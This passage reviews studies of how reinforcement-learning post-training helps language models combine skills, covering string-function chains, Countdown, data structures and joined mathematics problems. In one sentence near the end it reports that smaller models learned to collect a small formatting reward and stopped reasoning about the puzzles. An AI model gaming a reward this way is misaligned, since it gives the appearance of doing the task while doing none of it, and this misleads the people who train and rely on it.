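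RL on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and was close to zero on longer chains. When the RL data included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, but was only about 2% on chains of six. These gains include length generalisation, since no RL problem used more than two functions.

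The model's accuracy still fell quickly as the chains got longer. After RL on pairs, it got 64% of new pairs right, as it would if it applied each function correctly 80% of the time. At that rate it would get 51% of three-function chains and 41% of four-function chains right, but its actual accuracy on both was far lower. One possible reason is that functions such as func_15 lengthen the string, which makes the next function harder to apply.

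Yuan and colleagues also compared RL with repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs. Rejection fine-tuning reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. Both methods reinforce correct attempts, so that alone cannot explain the difference. RL also makes failed attempts less likely and constantly draws new attempts from the updated model, but the experiment does not separate these two effects. It also leaves open whether worked examples from a better teacher would have worked as well as RL.

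The models' mistakes also changed after RL on pairs of functions. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the responses to three-function problems. Before this training, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the composition, for example by analysing only one function. Afterwards, this error disappeared, and most failures were mistakes in applying an individual function.

Llama may already have learned some composition in pretraining, though. Its pretraining text almost certainly contained a lot of code with nested functions, so only the function names were new. Training on single functions may have biased it towards applying one function per problem, and RL on pairs may have corrected that bias.

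The effect carried over to another task. In Countdown, a model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, as in (3 + 5) × 2 = 16. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although neither used any Countdown problems. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs solved about 6%, while the others solved almost none. A model with the same RL on strings but no training in Countdown's basic skills failed completely. RL may have taught a general habit of working through every part of a problem, but the model could use it only where it already had the individual skills.

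### When the gap between models widens

Yuan and colleagues used the same models to criticise the usual pass@k comparison. The model without RL caught up on single functions and pairs as the number of attempts rose, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the RL-trained model's lead grew on longer chains. With five functions, the lead rose from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could hide this difference.

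However, a growing lead does not prove that RL created an ability. Suppose RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 1%. Its lead over the original model is about one percentage point with a single attempt and 62 points with 100 attempts, but shrinks to 37 points with 10,000 because the original model begins to succeed too. Whether the lead grows or shrinks therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers allow. Yuan and colleagues accept that any reasonable model would succeed with unlimited attempts, and treat about 1,000 as a practical limit.

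The same improvement can also look like amplification or like a new ability, depending on whether one measures single steps or whole chains. If RL raises a model's chance of handling each step in a five-step chain from 10% to 90%, its chance of completing the chain rises from 0.001% to 59%. The model could already do each step occasionally, but before RL even 1,000 attempts at the chain would have had only a 1% chance of producing a complete solution.

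### When reinforcement learning did not extend composition

RL on linked problems had no effect in one version of the finite-field experiment in *Select and Improve*. The model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, first learned arithmetic modulo 11, with unfamiliar names for the numbers. In some problems it had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then multiplying by 4 gives 5, the starting number was 1, because (1 + 3) × 4 = 16 and 16 − 11 = 5. A linked problem joined such problems together, so that the answer to one was used in the next.

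When SFT included linked two-part problems, RL greatly improved accuracy on problems with three to five parts. When SFT included only unlinked problems, the same RL produced no improvement, even though the model had learned the separate skills. The paper concludes that RL can strengthen composition but does not teach it from scratch, and acknowledges the tension with Yuan's result.

Other experiments in the paper show the same dependence on SFT. The model could learn to solve a problem by following the operations forwards or by undoing them from the end. If SFT contained both strategies in random order, the model learned within about 40 steps of RL to choose the one that suited each problem. Accuracy on problems with six to nine operations rose from 47% to almost 96%. A model that had learned only the backward strategy stayed at about 12% accuracy on problems that suited the forward one,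 so RL did not lead it to discover the alternative.

RL did improve how well a model applied a strategy it had already learned to longer problems. On problems that suited the backward strategy, the backward-only model's accuracy rose from 39% to 96%. But this gain required RL on problems with six to nine operations. RL on problems as short as those in SFT lowered accuracy to 26%.

### What the models had practised before

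These results may differ because the models had already been trained to do different things. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied questions that combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt might state that Amina Khan is the new chief editor of a magazine, while the model has to remember who her business partner is and what he does. The researchers invented the people, so the model could not have learned about them in pretraining.

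Cheng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on questions it could answer from memory alone and questions it could answer from the prompt alone. RL on 12,800 questions that needed both sources then nearly doubled its accuracy on such questions. The gain extended to new sequences of familiar relations and to relations that had not appeared in any training question. Models first trained on only one of the two types of question generalised poorly after the same RL.

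The RL-trained model kept its lead over the model it started from even with 512 attempts per question. In a second comparison, SFT had already included questions that needed both sources, and the model without RL caught up within about 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL creates new combined skills only when a model has first learned the separate ones, and otherwise amplifies what the model can already do.

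But their "atomic" questions each required two to five facts, and SFT included written reasoning that joined them. So the model could already link facts from one source, and RL taught it to link facts across sources. In this respect the result supports *Select and Improve*, where RL also extended a form of composition that SFT had introduced.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* used a version of Yuan's string task. After SFT on chains of three functions, the model got only 4.8% of new four-function chains right. RL on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same number of RL steps on three-function chains raised it to 42.6%. RL worked best when its chains were different from those in SFT, and worst when SFT had already covered all of them. However, leaving four of the individual functions out of SFT lowered accuracy on new three-function chains after RL from 55% to 36%.

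Here is what the models had practised in each experiment:

| Experiment | Composition in SFT | Problems in RL | Result on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | none | pairs of functions | 5% to about 30% with three functions |
| *Select and Improve*, unlinked SFT | no linked problems | three to five linked parts | no improvement |
| *Select and Improve*, linked SFT | two linked parts | three to five linked parts | large improvement |
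| Cheng and colleagues | two to five facts from one source | facts from both sources | accuracy nearly doubled |
| *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* | three functions | three functions | 4.8% to 42.6% with four functions |

Yuan's model improved without composition in SFT, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The size of the first RL problems may explain more. Yuan's model started RL with pairs, some of which it could already solve, so GRPO had successes to reinforce. In *Select and Improve*, RL started with at least three linked parts. A model that had never linked two parts may have succeeded too rarely to learn anything.

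On this account, a model must first start succeeding at short combinations, either through SFT or through RL on problems short enough for it to solve by chance. The account fits all five results but is untested, because *Select and Improve* did not try RL on two-part problems without linked examples in SFT. Other differences between the studies could also matter. Llama 3.1 8B is about five times as large as Qwen2.5 1.5B, and nested functions were probably more familiar to Llama than linked problems in an invented number system were to Qwen.

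In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained their own transformer on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules to avoid uncertainty about pretraining. They then trained it with RL that rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned to solve held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved results early on but then levelled off, which supports Yuan's finding on a different task.

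Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining, and found that new strategies appeared only when it had organised the simple rules into procedures for reducing an expression. RL could then compress these procedures into fewer steps. In logic, for instance, one can simplify "(A and B) or (A and not B)" to "A and (B or not B)", then to "A and true", and finally to "A". A compressed strategy would go straight from the first expression to "A".

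They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model could find compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the original model rarely found in 1,024. It could also apply the shortcuts to new variables and to a type of simplification that training had never required. This is good evidence that RL can make a strategy reliable even if the model rarely succeeds with it at first. But the original models did occasionally succeed, so the result does not contradict the claim that RL needs some initial successes to reinforce.

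### Combining skills in mathematics and programming

If models need combined problems in RL to learn to combine skills, practising the skills separately should not be enough. *OMEGA* mostly supports this. It used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical skills only in isolation. Accuracy on one of these skills, working with rotated polygons, rose from 13% to over 80%, but accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by 6 percentage points or less.

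However, some of these problems required more than combining two skills. In one case, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the real roots of polynomials. The test then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so the model could not find it by finding the real roots of both polynomials. It also had to realise that polynomials have common divisors in the same sense as whole numbers. RL did not improve the model's score on this combination, but the model may have failed as much because it lacked this idea as because it could not combine the skills. Some of the separate skills also remained weak. For example, the pattern matching score rose only from 6% to 22%.

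*RL Grokking Recipe* found much better transfer in programming. Qwen3-4B wrote programs to predict the position of a bouncing ball. It trained on six features separately, including gravity, rotating containers and several balls, with 1,000 problems for each. It then solved 60–70% of problems with new combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, compared with almost none before RL. It scored 70–85% on problems with one feature. If success on each feature were independent, those scores would predict 49–72% on problems that combine two, so combining features seems to have added little or no difficulty.

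The paper attributes the contrast to the structure of the tasks. A programmer can often add gravity to a simulation by inserting a few lines, whereas combining mathematical methods may require a new idea. Even a program for one feature has to move the ball, detect collisions and calculate the bounce, so RL already rewarded the model for combining several operations. The experiments also used different models and different amounts of training data, so it is hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from the subject matter.

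### A long plateau and a sudden jump

During training on the bouncing-ball problems, the success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports an even sharper change on puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a computer game about sorting robots by the colours on their tapes. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The paper invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining.

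Qwen3-4B solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL made no progress because there were no successes to reward. The researchers therefore first gave programs partial credit for the share of test cases they passed. After about 100 steps, progress stalled with the rate of complete solutions still below 1%. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

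The paper calls this grokking, but the networks in the arithmetic experiments had memorised their training examples long before they could handle new ones. In this paper's experiments, performance even on the training problems was close to zero until the jump.

A simple calculation shows why RL can produce such a plateau. Suppose a single adjustable number θ determines the probability of success, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training changes θ in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. The probability then grows at the rate

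dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

The success rate takes about 1,000 units of time to rise from 0.1% to 10%, but only 27 to rise from 10% to 90%. Rare successes provide little to learn from, and each improvement makes further successes more common. The same basic explanation applies to real models trained with GRPO, although they have billions of parameters and GRPO reduces the contrast by rescaling rewards within each group.

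With partial credit, the model passed slightly more test cases on a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles but never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit if the skills matched. Practice at recognising colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the sequence puzzles, but practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated colours as binary digits did not.

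### Problems that need a new kind of solution

RL on familiar problems helped even less with the problems that *OMEGA* calls transformative. In one example, the model learns to count the words it can make from a limited supply of letters by listing cases. The test problem is to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Counting all 3ⁿ possible words and subtracting the three that use only one letter is much easier than listing cases. For n = 5, the answer is 243 − 3 = 240.

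RL improved performance on familiar problems, but accuracy on those that needed a new method often stayed at 0%. Accuracy on one group of problems rose by 10 percentage points, but the model was still using the old method and succeeded only on simple cases where it happened to work. RL lowered accuracy on unfamiliar matrix-rank problems from 70% to about 40%, apparently by reinforcing an unsuitable approach. The problems on which the bouncing-ball model scored near zero involved special repeating paths that required a different analysis.

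In these tests, RL never rewarded the new method, because the training problems could be solved without it. The *Manufactoria* model did find an unfamiliar strategy, but it trained directly on puzzles that required one and received partial credit to get started. The near-zero scores are therefore evidence that RL on familiar problems does not prepare a model to invent new methods, but they do not show that RL could never find one if training rewarded it.

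## Training on combined tasks compared with training on separate skills

Tasks that need a single skill are usually easier to write and check than tasks that combine several, so developers could save work if training a model on each skill separately were enough to teach it to combine them. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with string functions, RL on single functions barely improved performance on pairs. Researchers have since made similar comparisons using data structures, arithmetic puzzles, mathematics problems and programs.

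### Tasks as dependency graphs

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow joins two nodes if the later one needs the earlier one's output. The graphs have three levels of difficulty.

At the first level, a task repeats a single skill, applying it each time to the previous result. For example, building a binary search tree means inserting numbers one at a time into the existing tree, with smaller numbers going to the left of a node and larger ones to the right. Inserting 5, then 2, then 8 puts 5 at the top, with 2 on its left and 8 on its right.

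Chains at the second level mix several skills. For example, after building the tree above, the model might have to delete 2 and then insert 3, which puts 3 where 2 was.

Graphs at the third level branch and merge. To build a segment tree, the model repeatedly splits a list in half, works out a summary of each half, and merges the summaries. Each summary contains the sum of the numbers and the highest totals of three kinds of unbroken run. For the list −1, 3, 4, −2, the last merge looks like this:

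| Part of the list | Sum | Best run from the left end | Best run to the right end | Best run anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, −2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| whole list | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The best run in the whole list is 3, 4. Its total of 7 adds the best run ending at the left half's right end to the best run starting at the right half's left end. In a chain, each step needs only the latest result, but here the model has to finish the right half and then go back to its result from the left half.

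### What each kind of training taught

He et al. trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on five data structures, including arrays and binary search trees, and on segment trees. They used RL to train one copy on atomic tasks, such as inserting one number into a tree, and another on composed tasks, which required the final result of several listed operations. Both copies earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Training problems ranged in size from 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. For the five data structures, size means the number of items stored at the start and, in composed tasks, also the number of operations.

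Training on composed tasks improved accuracy on those tasks and preserved or improved it on atomic ones. Training on atomic tasks often improved accuracy on those tasks but did little for composed ones. The gain on composed tasks was small when the model had to repeat insertions, and there was little or none when insertions and deletions alternated. OLMo-3-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern on mixed operations. On segment trees, accuracy after atomic training quickly fell to almost zero as the lists grew. Accuracy after composed training also dropped sharply, but it was much higher.

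Composed training had an advantage in this comparison because it gave more practice at each operation. Both copies trained for 30 updates, but each composed problem contained several operations. On segment trees, the model probably had little left to learn from atomic training, because the original model already solved nearly all the atomic tasks, and a model learns nothing under GRPO from a group of attempts that are all correct. The result is still useful to developers, since more RL on skills that a model has mastered provides almost no training signal.

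### Errors that separate practice can hide

He and colleagues explain the difference with an upper limit on how often a model fails a composed task:

P(failure) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the atomic training tasks. C measures how well atomic practice covers the situations that arise in composed tasks, such as deleting 2 from a particular tree. For each situation, the average number of times it arises in a composed task, assuming no earlier mistakes, is divided by its share of atomic practice. C is the largest of these ratios.

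For a task with T steps, C is at least T, and it equals T only if practice contains every situation in the same proportions as the composed tasks. With 20 steps and an atomic error rate of 1%, the lowest possible limit is 20%. If one situation arises in every composed task but makes up only 0.1% of practice, C is at least 1,000, so the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

In the worst case, a model with a small atomic error rate can fail the composed task every time. Suppose a model has to append the numbers 1 to 20 to a list, one at a time, and gets only the last step wrong. If all 20 steps appear equally often in atomic practice, its atomic error rate is 5%, but it never completes the composed task. If it instead had an independent 5% chance of error at each step, it would succeed 36% of the time.

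Practice on atomic tasks cannot prepare a model for branching, where several operations are ready at once and the model has to choose one, because an atomic task never involves a choice. The limit also assumes, optimistically, that a model performs a step as well inside a long problem as on its own.

Success transfers more easily from composed tasks to atomic tasks than the reverse, because the first step of a composed task is itself an atomic task. If a mistake in that step always ruins the final answer, a model that solves 90% of composed tasks gets at most 10% of first steps wrong, however long the tasks are. This guarantee covers only situations that can occur in a first step. Both results relate accuracy on one kind of task to accuracy on the other, but they don't explain how RL brings a model to high accuracy on composed tasks.

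### Longer problems, new skills and tool calls

He and colleagues also tried SFT on mixed insertions and deletions, using worked solutions that a program generated from hand-written templates. SFT did well on problem sizes seen in training but much worse on larger problems, where RL held up better. Because the solutions followed fixed templates, the result may not apply to training on more varied examples.

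Composed training helped much less when the test required a new skill. One copy of the model was trained to build binary search trees and then tested on building k-d trees, which store points and require splitting them along a chosen dimension. The gain was small, and training directly on k-d trees worked far better. Gains were also modest when the researchers presented familiar problems as stories, such as patients booking appointments at a clinic.

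In a pilot study on tool use, the model had to translate a request into one or more function calls. Each version of the training used only 300 examples. Training on single calls did not carry over well to requests that needed several, whereas training on several calls worked for both. But the requests that needed several calls involved independent tasks, such as checking the weather in several cities, and the model wrote all the calls in one answer, so no call could use another's result. Training on single calls may simply have taught the model to stop after one. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about agents that must use the result of one tool to decide what to do with the next.

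### Countdown puzzles and their shapes

In these experiments, the harder composed tasks are mostly longer ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Yuan and colleagues also used, to separate length from structure. They represented each solution as an expression tree, with the last operation at the top and the numbers at the ends of the branches. A tree is left-heavy if the left side of the last operation contains more numbers, right-heavy if the right side does, and balanced if the two sides contain equally many.

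The same puzzle can have solutions of different shapes. Here are three ways to make 2 from 20, 4, 3 and 2, along with how often three sizes of Qwen2.5 were right when they answered in that shape after RL:

| Shape | Solution | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 × 3 − 20 ÷ 2 = 12 − 10 | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Left-heavy | (20 − 2) ÷ 3 − 4 = 6 − 4 | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Right-heavy | 20 − (4 + 2) × 3 = 20 − 18 | 73% | 76% | 86% |

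The percentages are averages over all four-number patterns that end with a subtraction. A pattern is a solution with letters in place of numbers, such as A − (B + C) × D. There are 114 patterns with three or four numbers, but 18 of them never appeared when Park and colleagues sampled 10,000 puzzles from an existing Countdown dataset. They therefore built a more even dataset, with up to 4,000 examples of each pattern.

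The models trained on puzzles with three and four numbers and were then tested on puzzles with more, to measure length generalisation. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, the trained models solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles, compared with 2–8% before RL, and 41–45% of six-number puzzles. They were much less reliable on a single attempt, averaging 36–46% with five numbers and 10–18% with six.

To test new combinations at a familiar length, the researchers left out of training puzzles built from A ÷ B + C or from 14 related four-number patterns. After RL, the model used A ÷ B + C correctly in about 55% of attempts at puzzles built from it, up from about 1%. Among the related patterns, correct use rose to about 70% for A ÷ B + C ÷ D but only to 0.2% for (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D.

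Park and colleagues state that training gave the model no signal about these patterns. That is true only if none of the remaining puzzles could also be solved using one of these patterns. For example, 6, 2 and 1 make 4 both as 6 − 2 × 1 and as 6 ÷ 2 + 1, and RL rewards either answer.

### Why right-heavy solutions are harder

During RL, the models learned balanced patterns first and usually had the most trouble with right-heavy ones. Balanced solutions with four numbers have only two levels of operations, which may explain why they are easier. Left-heavy and right-heavy solutions both have three, so depth cannot explain the difference between them. Park and colleagues propose a "lookahead bottleneck" as the explanation. To write 20 − (4 + 2) × 3 from left to right, a model has to commit to "20 −" before it writes (4 + 2) × 3, the part that must equal 18.

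The difference was clearest in the smallest model. For patterns ending in a division, it answered 77% of left-heavy ones correctly and 61% of right-heavy ones. In the largest model, the gap for division was only three percentage points, and for subtraction it did slightly better on right-heavy patterns. Increasing model size may therefore reduce the problem, although the averages come from only two or three training runs per model.

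The researchers then had the 3B model write every operator before both of its inputs, as in sub(20, mul(add(4, 2), 3)). In this notation, both shapes require planning ahead, and the difference in how readily the model learned them mostly disappeared. This result fits the explanation but adds little support, because the same model's average accuracy on the two shapes had differed by only one or two points in ordinary notation.

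With SFT on four-number puzzles, the model learned patterns in the opposite order, starting with right-heavy ones. Park and colleagues conclude that the order depends on RL and not just on the puzzles. However, this was a single SFT run without a chain of thought, and the model solved few patterns reliably. They counted a pattern as learned at 50% accuracy, compared with 80% for RL.

They also looked for the same preference in formal proofs, using a theorem prover trained with both SFT and RL. The longer part came second in 35% of the two-part proofs in its SFT data, compared with 29% of those the model wrote for similar problems. The pre-RL model was not available, so RL may not have caused the change.

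### Joining existing problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, make combined tasks from mathematics problems that already have answers. Suppose one problem asks how many whole numbers divide 12 (the answer is 6), and another asks for the area of a rectangle with sides of 10 and 7. The joined problem calls the first answer X, replaces the side of 10 with Y, and adds that Y is 4 more than X. The final answer is still 70, so answers to the joined problem can be checked against the existing answer to the second problem.

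As a model improves during RL, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt, and it learns nothing from those. When Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems, the share it solved every time rose to about 75%, leaving only around 3,000 useful problems. Joining the easy problems together makes them difficult again, and 12,000 problems give almost 144 million ordered pairs.

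Xu and colleagues trained four base models on either the original problems or about 199,000 joined pairs, with the same number of updates. They tested the models on chains of three problems and on six standard tests, four in mathematics and two covering a wider range of subjects:

| Model | Chains of three, original problems | Chains of three, joined pairs | Standard tests, original problems | Standard tests, joined pairs |
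|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.3% | 69.4% | 28.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4% | 73.7% | 31.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 80.4% | 37.5% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.5% | 78.4% | 29.2% | 39.7% |

The gains on chains of three partly reflect practice with unusual wording, since only the models trained on pairs had seen problems linked by X and Y. The standard tests do not use this wording, so the smaller gains there are better evidence of a general improvement. They also fit the finding that composed training helps with single tasks. Some scores fell, however, including the 14B model's score on the GPQA science questions, which dropped from 55.0% to 54.2%.

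Xu and colleagues say that larger models benefit more, but this conclusion depends heavily on the 30B model. After RL on the original problems, it scored only 15.5% on the mathematics tests, below the 4B model's 16.6%, so it had an unusual amount of room to improve. Across the other three models, the average gain on all six tests grew only from 3.3 to 4.3 percentage points.

The link between the problems seems to matter. With the training set limited to 12,000 problems, the 4B model averaged 30.3% after training on joined pairs. Training on the same pairs placed side by side without a link gave 24.8%, worse than training on the original problems. Supplying the first answer also removed the benefit, with an average of 28.0%. Only 0.43% of the attempts the researchers analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong first answer, so rewarding the final answer also rewarded getting the first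 part right.

Training the 4B model only on chains of three problems worked no better than training it only on pairs. Training it on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three did help, raising its average to 36.4%. This sequence involved more training overall, but extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gain. In a separate test on problems that a partly trained model could already solve, further training on the original problems added 0.4 points, while training on joined pairs added 2.7.

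### Building harder examples from a model's own answers

Joining problems together still requires known answers. *Compositional Self-Improvement* investigates whether a model can supply them itself. The model solves the parts of a problem, and a fixed rule usually combines its answers into a training answer for the whole problem. The model then trains to solve the whole problem directly and repeats the process with harder problems.

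In one experiment, a small transformer learned to add numbers of three to seven digits. It split longer numbers into blocks, added each pair of blocks and joined the sums. After eight rounds, it correctly added 93.7% of test pairs with 8 to 23 digits. A model that trained on its own direct answers to the long sums stayed at 0% accuracy on numbers longer than seven digits.

The method failed in three ways:

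- **Wrong answers to the parts.** In a task of finding a route through connected rooms, a model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms. A model that started with 79.9% reached only 19.4%.
- **A faulty rule for joining.** To add 1250 and 1370, the model adds 12 + 13 = 25 and 50 + 70 = 120, and the rule joins these as 25120 instead of 2620. Without a filter to remove sums in which a digit carries across blocks, average accuracy was 33.5% instead of 93.7%.
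- **Missing kinds of example.** Another task asks for the longest run of one symbol in a string. If the two halves are 24777 and 77315, the longest run is five 7s, but the rule compares only the runs of three and two. A filter can remove such errors, but then no training example teaches the model about longer runs that cross the join. Accuracy approached zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half, although the model scored 97.6% overall.

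The filtered addition model could also handle sums with carries across blocks, even though its joined training examples contained none. Its training data did include carries within blocks, and it seems to have applied the same operation in new positions. Filtering therefore does less harm when the model can still learn the missing operation from the remaining examples.

A similar method helped Qwen3.5 models answer questions that require several facts from a set of passages. The 9-billion-parameter version improved from 38.3% to 51.5% on four-step questions. But the original model often did as well or better when it was given the steps at test time and answered them one by one, so training mainly removed the need to supply the steps. On two-step questions, for instance, the original model scored 63.4% this way, compared with 59.2% for the trained model answering in one go.

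SFT on self-made examples can also get RL started. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, a small transformer that had been trained on chains of one and two string functions was then trained with RL on chains of five. It generated 80 million tokens without producing a correct answer, so it received no reward. After a short period of SFT on self-made examples, only 77% of which were correct, RL reached 19.2% accuracy with half as many tokens. This leaves open whether RL on chains of three and four would have worked as a first step.

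The warm start mattered much less when direct RL could already find some solutions. On Python programs that combine three functions, direct RL reached 54.3%, while RL after the warm start reached 55.6% with half as many tokens.

### Choosing training tasks

Together, these experiments favour teaching the separate skills until they are fairly reliable, then spending much of the remaining training on combinations the model can solve at least occasionally. The easiest combinations are not always the best starting point. In Countdown, the smaller models often learned to collect a small reward for correct formatting and stopped reasoning about the puzzle. The 1.5B model never got past this stage in three runs when it trained only on three-number puzzles, or in three runs without right-heavy patterns. It got past it in all three runs when it trained only on four-number puzzles, and in all three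 with a random half of all the patterns.

A model also combines a skill better when training has combined that skill with others. *Compositional Self-Improvement* trained a model on 119 text-processing commands separately, but included only 89 of them in programs that combined commands. On programs of two to six commands, the model averaged 88% when all the commands had appeared in combined programs during training, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. It could still write the other 30 commands on their own. Each important skill should therefore probably appear in several combinations, though a training set does not need to include every combination.

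The evidence is most limited for tasks that branch and merge. Segment trees were the hardest for He's model, whereas balanced Countdown solutions, which also merge two branches, were the easiest for Park's. A balanced solution with four numbers has only three operations, while a segment tree for 30 numbers has 59 nodes, each with a four-part summary. The difficulty may come from the number of results a model must track, but neither experiment varied this separately from the task.

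Most of these tasks also specify which skills to use and in what order. Countdown is an exception, but its only skills are the four operations of arithmetic. Joined problems can combine subjects. Training on pairs that linked physics to mathematics raised the 4B model's average to 32.6%, compared with 29.5% for training on the two subjects in turn, but only a number passes from one problem to the next. None of these experiments tests how best to train a model for real projects, which often require it to work out which skills it needs and to carry a plan, a piece of code or an uncertain conclusion from one step to the next.
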